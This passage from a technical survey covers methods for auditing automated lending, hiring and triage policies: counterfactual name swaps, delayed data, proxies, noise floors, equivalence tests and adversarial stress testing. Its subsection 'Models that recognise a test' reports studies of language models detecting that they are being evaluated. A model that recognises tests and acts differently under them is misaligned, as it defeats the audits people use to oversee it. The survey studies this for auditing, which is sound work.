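After the cutoff, including company names adds 5 points, which is the value of the context minus the harm from distraction. If names had the same net effect before the cutoff, the other 5 of the 10 points came from look-ahead bias. Someone who had only the first row would have attributed all 10 points to look-ahead bias. The calculation underestimates the bias if the model can recognise companies despite the mask.

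If there are enough cases from after the model's cutoff, it is simpler to test only on those, with the names left in. The lender in the example would have to wait at least 90 days after the first such loan for an outcome, and start again whenever it adopts a model with a later cutoff. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the policy can look up what happened.

### Delaying a source at decision time

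A delay test simulates failures in daily operation. The tester runs each case three times: with the current version of a source, with an older version, and without the source. The older version should be the applicant's record as it stood, say, 30 days earlier. The run without the source should use the baseline value that the production software inserts.

In the toy lending policy, the lender requires 40 points. Four applicants each have favourable income records (30 points). Some also have a favourable credit report (15 points), and none has any other favourable input.

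| Credit report | Current report | Report 30 days old | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable throughout | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Became unfavourable last week | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Became favourable last week | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unfavourable throughout | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

As the second applicant shows, old credit data can lead to wrongful approvals. A lender that tested only with the report missing would miss this and conclude that a failure of its credit data can cause only wrongful refusals. Old data is also harder to notice than a missing report, because the file looks complete.

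Using an old report can flip a decision only if the report has since changed, so the overall flip rate can be misleading. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants' reports changed in the last 30 days, and using the old report flips the decision for 20 of those applicants. The flip rate is 2% over all applicants but 50% among those whose reports changed. The tester should give both rates and repeat the test with several delays, such as 1, 7, 30 and 90 days, to find out how old a report can be before the flips exceed the tolerance.

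A lender may also claim that its policy refers an application to a person when the credit report is too old. A tester can check this by changing only the report's date. A different fault occurs when software stores an old report and labels it with today's date. No policy can detect that from the label, so the lender has to check the age of the data before the policy receives it. Sfiris's safeguard for shopping agents does this for prices by checking the price again just before the purchase.

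A file may be inconsistent when some of its inputs are delayed. For instance, a current bank statement may show a new loan that the old credit report lacks. Other tests should discard inconsistent cases, but the tester should keep them here because real delays produce the same inconsistencies.

### Hidden attributes and their proxies

The toy policy has no input for nationality. But suppose 80% of citizens can get a favourable confirmation from their employer, and only 50% of foreign workers can. Among applicants whose only other favourable input is their income records, those with a confirmation have 40 points and get the loan, while those without one have 30 and don't. The lender therefore approves 80% of these citizens and 50% of these foreign workers, even though changing the nationality on the form would not change any decision.

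The employer's confirmation is a proxy, an input that carries information about an attribute the policy doesn't receive. Removing the strongest proxy may not help much, because the policy can combine weak ones. If three inputs each indicate a person's group correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of the three is correct 84% of the time. A model trained on past decisions may learn such combinations without anyone intending it.

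To confirm that the attribute is hidden, the tester should first change it at the source and compare the exact inputs that reach the model. This can reveal, for example, that the lender removed the sex field but still passes on application text that mentions "my husband". If the inputs are identical, a deterministic policy must give the same decision, and the test establishes nothing about proxies.

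### A per-decision hiring audit

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tests proxies by changing them. The auditor divides a candidate's features into merit features, such as education, and protected ones, which include attributes such as sex and their close proxies. The software scores the candidate once as submitted and once with all protected features set to the values of the advantaged group. The difference is

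$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x')$$

where $s$ is the score and $x'$ the changed candidate. If the two scores fall on different sides of the threshold, the software flags the decision. One candidate in the study scored 28.1 and was unsuccessful, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced with the other values.

Testing each decision takes only two queries and no access to the model's code. Every flag comes with two inputs that received different decisions, so anyone who can query the same model can confirm it. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence, because the method misses any proxy that the auditor didn't list.

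Barach tested the method on two public datasets, Adult and COMPAS, using models trained for the study. Adult contains census records, and the study treated an income above $50,000 as equivalent to advancing in a hiring process. COMPAS concerns the risk of reoffending. Neither contains hiring decisions. The models also received the protected attributes directly, so the results are weak evidence about an employer's model that has only proxies.

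On the Adult dataset, the audit flagged 8.0% of decisions. In only 0.9%, the model rejected a candidate it would have advanced with the advantaged group's values. In the other 7.1%, it advanced a candidate it would have rejected with those values, which is strange if they are an advantage. Age may explain this, since the study treats people over 40 as disadvantaged although they may well earn more than younger people. Barach doesn't discuss this.

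The paper emphasises that the size of $\Delta$ identifies flipped decisions with an AUROC of 0.963, against 0.672 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups. But the same two queries determine both $\Delta$ and whether a decision counts as flipped, so this result does not test $\Delta$ against independently established bias. Ranking decisions by $\Delta$ is also unnecessary for finding the harmed candidates. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest $\Delta$ would find 55% of them, whereas sorting the flipped decisions by direction identifies all of them in 0.9% of decisions.

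For an employer, Barach's most useful result is that a large disparity can remain even after every flagged decision is reversed. United States regulators divide the rate at which a disadvantaged group advances by the rate for the most successful group, and treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. On the Adult dataset, reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below that threshold. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to merit features such as education and working hours, which are themselves correlated with sex.

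### Following a removed feature through its descendants

*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) presents a test for models that have had a feature removed. Its example is a lender that stops using an applicant's precise location but still uses commuting distance, which the software calculates from location and workplace. Changing the location alone has no effect on the new model, but when an applicant moves, the commuting distance changes, and so does the predicted risk.

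CAFÉ therefore changes the removed feature and then recalculates its descendants, the inputs that the feature influences. The tester has to supply a causal graph showing which inputs influence which others. If income and location are correlated only because both depend on something else, such as a person's profession, the graph has no arrow from location to income, and income stays the same when CAFÉ changes location.

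The recalculation preserves whatever is particular to the person. Suppose people in the city centre commute 5 kilometres on average and people in a suburb 25. An applicant in the centre who commutes 8 kilometres is 3 above the average, so after an imagined move to the suburb the software assigns her 28. It then compares the model's predictions for both versions and averages the size of the difference over all test cases:

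$$I = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \left| M(x_1) - M(x_0) \right|$$

Here $M$ is the model's prediction, $n$ is the number of cases, and $x_1$ and $x_0$ are the same case with two different values of the removed feature. Repeating the test with the descendants held fixed measures only the direct influence.

Mazhar and Galhotra first used two artificial datasets for which they knew the true influences. For each, they tested 60 models that still depended on the removed feature and 15 that didn't. CAFÉ identified all 60 in both datasets and raised no false alarms. Four methods that change only the feature itself, including SHAP, found 75% of the dependent models. They missed every model that had been retrained without the feature, the most obvious way to remove it, although 84% to 93% of the feature's influence remained.

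On the Adult data, the researchers retrained a model without the column for sex and estimated that 94% of its influence remained. Much of that influence passed through a column on family relationships, which records whether someone is a husband or a wife. For education, the estimate was 32%, and it fell only to 27% when they also removed occupation. The true influences in these real data are unknown, so the percentages depend on the order of causes that the researchers assumed. It is more certain that some influence of sex remained, because "husband" and "wife" indicate a person's sex.

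The same approach can work for images. In a study of chest X-rays, removing the label that named the hospital reduced the hospital's influence on the model from 0.219 to 0.037. Some influence remained because each hospital's scanner gave the images a recognisable style. The researchers knew the true effect because they had simulated the scanner styles.

Strong influences can cancel out in an average. In one constructed example, the removed feature raised the prediction by 0.53 through one descendant and lowered it by 0.50 through another. The total was small enough to pass a moderate tolerance, even though the model relied heavily on both descendants. CAFÉ can measure each path separately, but a full audit of 240 cases took between 6,240 and 31,200 queries, compared with 480 for Barach's method. Skipping the separate path measurements reduced CAFÉ's queries by 81% to 92%.

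The graph is CAFÉ's main weakness. If it contains an arrow that doesn't exist in reality, CAFÉ may wrongly flag a sound model. One such arrow caused false alarms for 93% of the sound models on one dataset and 80% on the other. CAFÉ also doesn't test any real path that is missing from the graph. In the experiments, deleting the arrow to the most influential descendant didn't cause CAFÉ to miss any unsound models, but only because the influence also travelled by other routes.

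CAFÉ also counts every causal path from the removed feature as a violation, which may be stricter than an employer intends. Barach treats education as a merit feature and leaves it unchanged, while Mazhar and Galhotra's ordering allows sex to affect education, so their audit counts any effect of sex on the prediction through education. The two audits could therefore produce opposite results for the same model and data. An employer that claims its policy "does not use sex" has to specify whether it means the sex column, a list of proxies, or every path by which sex might affect the decision.

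## Checking that the test could have found a fault

A test that finds no change in a policy's decisions is reassuring only if it would have found any change large enough to matter. Suppose an auditor compares a lender's approval rates for two groups of names and reports no significant difference. If the test could detect only gaps of 30 percentage points or more, a gap of 10 points may well exist.

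The usual measure of what a test can detect is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest real effect that the test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates it as

$$\text{MDE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If the standard error of the approval gap is 2 points, the real gap has to be about 5.6 points. Halving this limit takes about four times as many independent cases.

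The smallest fault a test can reliably find may be large. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for types of question on which a language model made more errors than usual, but their procedure confirmed none in samples from two public benchmarks. They then ran the procedure on simulated data with a planted pattern, using the same sample sizes. It confirmed a 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 points to be confirmed in about 80% of simulations.

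### Run-to-run noise

The first check is to repeat unchanged cases. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a language model ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no written criteria. Average disagreement rates for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted them, so testers have to measure the noise of the policy they are auditing.

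Weng and colleagues subtract this rerun rate from the flip rate. The remainder can be misleading, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show. If a policy approves an applicant with probability $p$ under one name and $q$ under another, the expected flip rate is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\bigr] + (q-p)^2$$

The bracket contains the rerun rates under the two names, so the effect of the name adds only its square. A gap of 10 percentage points adds one point to the flip rate. If the tester measures the rerun rate only under the original name, the comparison can even go the wrong way:

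| Chance of approval, original name | Chance of approval, other name | Rerun rate, original name | Flip rate between names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 80% | 70% | 32% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 32% | 26% |

In the last row the name makes a 10-point difference, but the flip rate is lower than the rerun rate. A flip rate no higher than the rerun rate is therefore not evidence that names don't matter.

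Counting the flips in each direction is better. The exact McNemar test uses only the cases that flipped and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both directions were equally likely. If 20 applications flip, 16 of them against the second name, the probability is about 1.2%. With only four flips, even a split of four to none has a probability of 12.5%, so the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold. The test can also miss effects that favour some applicants and harm others.

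Switching off random sampling doesn't always remove the noise. It did for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through an outside provider still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If the lender's policy uses random sampling in daily use, a test without it also tests a different policy from the one the lender runs.

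For scores, *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark for counting in images, calculates the smallest gap between two single runs that can be distinguished from noise as $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across repeats. The average noise gave a threshold of 1.93 points, but $\sigma$ varied thirteenfold between models and conditions, so individual thresholds range from about 0.5 to 6.8 points.

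### Placebo changes

Repeating identical cases doesn't show how a policy responds to harmless edits. Testing that requires a placebo change, which is an edit that should make no difference and is about as large as the edit under test. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

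The placebo has to match the size of the edit. In another experiment, raising the share of reworded text from 5% to 60% increased the flip rate on one question from 5% to 13%. Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond the placebo, and none of the five concerned gender. In a separate comparison with run-to-run noise, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had shown effects, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the placebo.

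Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, also report that harmless rewording changes results more than repeating a run does. With sampling switched off, at most 2.7% of tasks changed outcome over ten runs, while rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning did. That ratio seems too high, because it appears to compare the spread of overall scores between reruns with the spread of individual outcomes between wordings.

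A placebo helps to identify why a decision flipped, but it doesn't show that the policy is sound. If changing a name flips 15% of a lender's decisions and paraphrasing flips 14%, the claim that names make no difference is still false. The lender's policy reacts to almost any edit, which is a different fault and perhaps a worse one.

Placebos can also strengthen a finding. In a selection task for models, *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted the word "White", "Black" or, as a neutral placebo, "standing". "Standing" lowered an accuracy score by 0.008, whereas "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102, so inserting a word did not by itself explain the larger shifts.

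### Planted faults

The most direct way to check a test is to plant a fault of known size and see whether the test finds it. Suppose a tester changes a copy of the toy lending policy so that it deducts 10 points from foreign applicants. Applicant B, who has 45 points, would lose the loan, but a protocol that tested nationality only on applicant A, who has 65, would miss the fault.

A tester can plant a fault in a model through its training data. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reversed some of the labels used to train a model to recognise toxic comments, at different rates for comments about white and Black people. This produced a gap of about 0.14 in AUROC between the groups, giving a known value against which to check the audit.

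A planted fault must not be easier to find than a real one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases and an auditor that starts from ten sample answers. If every biased answer were medically wrong and every other answer right, the auditor could find the bias by studying the mistakes. The researchers therefore matched the accuracy of the biased and unbiased answers.

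Yang and colleagues used a simpler check. They swapped the patient's gender and asked their two models whether the patient was male. The models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, so the method can find a very strong effect. This is little evidence that it can find weak ones, so a tester should plant faults near the smallest size that would matter.

### Equivalence margins

A test can show that an effect is smaller than a stated amount, called the equivalence margin, but not that it is exactly zero. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference unless the data show otherwise, so a small, noisy test usually finds no difference. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin $\delta$, and the policy passes only if the data rule this out. At the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$,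 as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves.

Suppose a lender sets a margin of 2 percentage points for the approval gap between two groups of names:

| 90% interval for the gap | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to +4 points | No significant difference | Fail |
| −0.8 to +1.2 points | No significant difference | Pass |
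| +0.3 to +0.9 points | Significant difference | Pass |

The first test was too small to support a conclusion. The last test found a real gap, but it was smaller than the lender had agreed to tolerate.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for audits of firms because they require the firm to prove that it complies. It takes the margin from the tolerances in existing regulatory guidance. The tester must fix the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could always choose one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins after seeing the data, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be and does not claim equivalence.

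### The number of comparisons

A tester who makes 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm:

$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0014 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

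$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and accepts that result and all those before it. The tester chooses $q$, often 0.05. With four p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three count as findings. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

Both corrections make real faults harder to find. A firm could improve its chances of passing by adding dozens of irrelevant comparisons, so the protocol should fix the list of comparisons in advance. Finding no significant effect after correction also does not show how large an effect might remain, so testers need the equivalence test as well.

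### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, combined most of these checks in a study of 40,726 requests to five language models. They took 12 applications from each of three domains (hiring, lending and medical triage) and paired every application with 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurred in these three domains.

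None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but a small ratings advantage for Black names is still plausible. Black names received hiring ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092, and the estimate for lending was almost the same. The equivalence test bounded the hiring advantage at 0.084 points, just below the 0.090 points in the charity study.

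For rankings, the margin was 0.067 places, the largest penalty in the charity study. The first hiring sample was too small to rule out a penalty that large. Vohra and Ravikiran then added 12,000 ranked applications, which reduced the estimate to 0.008 places and its upper bound to 0.052, below the margin. They decided to add these applications after seeing the first result, but they fixed the margin before running the extension and disclose this order.

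The paper gives limits of 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 for triage, both outside the margin. These are minimum detectable effects, whereas the 0.052 is the end of a confidence interval, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The standard errors allow a fairer comparison, because a 90% interval extends about 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate:

| Rankings | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Half-width of the 90% interval |
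|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, with the extension | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.077 |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.232 | 0.137 |

The intervals for lending and triage were too wide to fit inside a margin of 0.067 even if the estimates had been zero. The study therefore rules out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but does not show whether one exists in lending or triage.

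To check the test, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, on a scale where 1 is roughly one place. The test measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 as 0.03 and 0.08, but both intervals included zero, so it could not detect either one separately. The disputed effect of 0.067 lies between those two sizes. Because the disparities were added to the rankings, this check covered the analysis but not whether the models had picked up race from the names.

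The order of the list mattered about as much as race or gender. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect on rankings. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that position matters more.

Rewording the instructions seemed at first to have a large effect. Under one new wording, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names. But the schedule had assigned Black and White names to different applications. Under the original wording, the applications that now carried Black names had averaged 2.96, and those that now carried White names had averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01. In a new run that gave each application Black and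 White names equally often, the effect was +0.01. A tester can catch this error by comparing the original scores of the cases assigned to each group.

A single name can also create an apparent group effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traced the only apparent pattern it found to one name and recommended several names per group. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their analysis leaving out one name at a time, and no main estimate changed by more than 0.02.

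### Models that recognise a test

A test may also miss a fault because the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their own earlier requests in a new session and asked what the requests were for. This table gives the share of answers that named a fairness or bias test:

| Candidates in the ranking | Multiple choice | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
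| One application under four names, one per race | 100% | 89% |
| One application with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, with race balanced across the rankings | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, with names from one group only | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no comparison between races, so the 74% can't reflect recognition of a racial bias test. The multiple-choice question suggested "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an answer, and the models often chose it. The open question may miss some recognition, since models may not report all of it, and nobody validated the keyword rule that scored the answers.

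The models gave all four candidates the same rank whenever the applications were identical apart from the name. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and the instructions allowed ties. The study therefore can't show whether the models were being cautious because they recognised a test of racial bias, or were responding sensibly to otherwise identical applications. Because these candidates were always tied, only the disguised rankings could reveal a preference.

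Other measures of recognition depend just as much on the method. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Using a fixed set of questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, and 11.25% of the variation in how the models judged real conversations depended on which model had written them. Measures taken inside the model have the same problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the choice of model accounted for only a small share of the variation in scores computed from a model's internal activity.

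These studies measure whether a model can recognise a test, not whether recognition changes its decisions. A tester can investigate the effect on decisions by submitting the same kind of comparison in an obvious and a disguised form and seeing whether the results differ.

### Choosing the worst subgroup

Testers often look for the group of cases in which a policy does worst. Suppose a lender divides its applicants into 20 groups of 50, and changing a document's format has a 10% chance of flipping each decision, whatever the group. By chance alone, the worst group will typically show about nine flips, or 18%. That figure overstates the group's true rate because the tester used the same data to choose the group and to measure it. With new applicants, the group's rate would probably be closer to 10%.

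The remedy is to choose the group on one part of the data and measure it on another. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to workflows, which are different ways of organising a language model's work. The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all runs of the same task together.
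2. On the discovery set, choose the best workflow and search for the mix of tasks that most weakens its advantage. The rule that defines the mix may use only features known before the run, such as which tools a task requires.
3. Fix the rule and check whether it stays similar when the discovery tasks are resampled.
4. Apply the rule to the confirmation set and calculate bounds that allow for all planned claims together.

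The result for each claim is "confirmed", "not confirmed", or one of three statuses for claims that can't be judged properly. "Failed discovery" means no rule met the conditions. "Failed feasibility" means the chosen rule relied on too few confirmation tasks or broke another limit. "Abstained" means the rule was too unstable to reuse, even if its effect was measurable. In one experiment, the researchers damaged a model's answers to a group of legal questions. The procedure detected an effect, but its description of the affected questions kept changing under resampling, so the result was "abstained".

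They also tried the procedure on 80 customer-service tasks, half for discovery and half for confirmation. For one model, adding a planning step and a check raised success by 3.75 percentage points on the discovery tasks but left it unchanged on the confirmation tasks. Eight of that model's ten planned claims ended in abstention, and the other two were not confirmed. A team that measured success only on the discovery tasks might have adopted the extra steps for no benefit.

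Splitting the data made a modest difference in simulations. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so in 91.6% of trials when the same 1,000 cases served both purposes, and in 93.6% with separate sets. Repantis and colleagues found a larger effect on false alarms. In data with no real patterns, one version of their procedure selected at least one pattern in 23.0% of trials, but after a check on separate data, it confirmed at least one in 8.5% of trials. With the same check, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method did so in 1.4%.

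The split also leaves fewer cases for the final measurement. In simulations by Xu and colleagues with 200 confirmation tasks, the procedure found and confirmed a planted weakness 64.6% of the time. It had only a 3.9% chance of detecting a 10-point effect with 40 confirmation tasks, as in the customer-service study, and a rule that gave most weight to about 20 of them.

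## Red-teaming: searching for the change that breaks the decision

A fixed list of tests covers only the changes that its author thought of. Red-teaming is a search for the most damaging change, in which earlier results help the tester decide what to try next. For removals, the search looks for

$$\min_{|S| \leq K} m(x_{-S})$$

where $S$ is a set of at most $K$ input groups, $x_{-S}$ is the case without them, and $m$ is the margin. If the margin falls below zero, the decision has flipped.

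A lender needs a fixed list of changes to compare flip rates between versions of its policy, and a search to find examples of failures. The number of failures a search finds depends on how hard the tester looked, so it doesn't show how often the policy fails in use.

### The number of combinations

With 10 input groups, there are 10 single removals, 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 175 sets in total. With 40 groups, there are 40 single removals, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, or 10,700 sets. If a policy takes one second per decision, testing all 10,700 sets takes about three hours for one applicant and four months for a thousand. If the tester also rewords documents or changes amounts, they can't list every possible change.

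### Random, beam and learned search

Random search picks sets of inputs to remove without regard to earlier results. Suppose an application has 40 input groups and the decision flips only if one particular pair is missing. That pair and the 38 triples containing it make 39 damaging sets out of the 10,700 sets of one to three groups, so 200 random picks have about a 52% chance of including at least one. If the flip requires one particular triple, the chance is about 2%. Random search often misses rare failures, but it requires no assumptions about which inputs matter, and its results can be used to estimate the share of sets that flip the decision.

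Beam search needs far fewer runs than trying every set. If it keeps the five most damaging sets at each step, it reaches triples in at most $40 + 5 \times 39 + 5 \times 38 = 425$ runs. But it can discard inputs that substitute for each other, as in the toy lending policy. The tester can avoid this for pairs by first trying all 820 single and double removals, then using beam search only for larger sets. This could still miss three interchangeable inputs, since removing any two of them would have no effect.

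Monte Carlo tree search divides its runs between promising changes and neglected ones. It usually chooses the option with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the option's average result so far, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of tries across all options, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose 30% of 90 tests that began by removing the credit report flipped the decision, compared with 20% of 10 tests that began with the employer's confirmation. With $c = 0.5$, the values are 0.41 and 0.54, so the search tries the confirmation next. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a search of this type to find questions that language models get wrong, alternating between new topics and the surroundings of known failures. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) uses a different tree search to add distracting text to questions, with a penalty for long chains of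 additions.

Learned search trains a program to propose damaging changes, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards the program for its results. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained program can then be applied to new cases. The main weakness of this method is that the program may find one kind of failure and keep producing variations of it, because they already earn a reward.

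### Policies that act repeatedly

Many policies make a series of decisions, and each one affects the data used for the next. Suppose a lender reviews overdraft limits every month. In January a late salary payment makes a customer's income look slightly lower, and the policy trims her limit. The lower limit causes a payment to fail, the failed payment appears in February's data, and the policy cuts the limit again. A test of the January decision alone would have found only a small, reasonable adjustment.

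The number of possible tests also grows much faster. With 10 input groups, a tester can either leave each month's file intact or remove one of 175 sets of groups from it, so there are $176^{12}$, or about $9 \times 10^{26}$, possible tests over a year.

A policy that acts repeatedly may also be able to recover from a failure, but a single-decision test can't measure that ability. *Hell or High Water* (2025) gave language-model agents tasks in which software functions they relied on suddenly became unavailable. The agents could often identify the right function for a task but struggled to make and carry out a backup plan.

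### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail. The method dates from 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes it in full.

1. The tester puts the policy in a simulator and starts from a fixed situation.
2. At each step, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft.
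3. The policy responds, and the simulator calculates what happens next. It reports how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure occurred.
4. The search program receives a reward, which it uses to choose disturbances in later runs.

The reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{while the run continues} \end{cases}$$

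Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how far the system was from failing, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in situation $s$. The distance helps the program improve before it has found any failure. The bonus has to be large enough that even an unlikely failure scores higher than a run without one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. For example, three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have a joint probability of 0.005, while three with probabilities of 0.2 each have a joint probability of 0.008. The program would choose the second sequence, which contains no rare event.

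Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, so the researchers couldn't inspect its internal state. Their search instead controlled the simulator's random numbers, and replayed them to return to an earlier point. It found near collisions, in which aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

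The researchers started from situations likely to lead to a near collision and then searched for the worst continuation, so these percentages don't measure the risk of flying. In a separate set of about six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%.

The method has since spread to other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which used less computation and found failures that were more likely to occur.

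Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a search program to test software that steers a ship away from others. The program controls two other ships, while their 2025 version controlled one. It chooses up to five points for each ship to steer towards. Its reward favours courses that would intercept the ship under test and penalises abrupt changes of direction.

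The researchers compared three learning methods on 100 traffic situations, training each method five times. On average, the search programs caused a collision in 66.8%, 65.2% and 51.8% of situations. In two situations that the paper discusses, none of the methods caused a collision, apparently because the other ships couldn't reach the one under test. The method with the lowest average still found a collision that the other two missed, because it was more likely to make sharp turns. Testers with enough computing time should therefore run more than one kind of search, although a single training run in this study generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

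The paper says the trained program generalises across encounters, but the reported success rates come from the 100 situations used in training. The ship's avoidance software was also a simplified version that couldn't consider several threats at once, so the results provide little evidence about the software on real ships.

### Wrong observations in an unchanged world

In the ship tests, the search moves objects in the simulated world. A lender often has to deal with faulty data instead. For example, if a payroll provider sends an incomplete file, the borrower's income looks lower even though she earns as much as before.

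Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define this setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary that replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The policy chooses its action from $\hat{s}$, but the reward and next state depend on $s$ and the action taken. In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the policy observes the true state, but the world responds to its actions in the worst way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that researchers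 use "robust reinforcement learning" for both.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the expected total reward under the worst adversary satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where $a$ is the action, $s'$ the next state, $R$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The adversary may choose an observation that does little harm today if it leads to a worse position tomorrow, which is why testing each step separately can miss the worst case. In a small, fully known world, repeated application of this formula gives the exact answer. In larger ones, testers have to search.

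Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss from the worst adversary is at most $\alpha D$. Here $D$ is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities (their total variation distance) that any permitted false observation causes, and

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

This bound is often too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, but the total reward always lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%. For a policy that always chooses a single action, one flip makes $D$ equal to 1 and the bound uninformative.

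The result also depends on $B(s)$. If a lender permits income to look 5% lower, the test covers small data errors but not a missing payslip. If the lender permits it to look like any amount, hardly any useful lending policy could pass.

### Language-model agents under combined shocks

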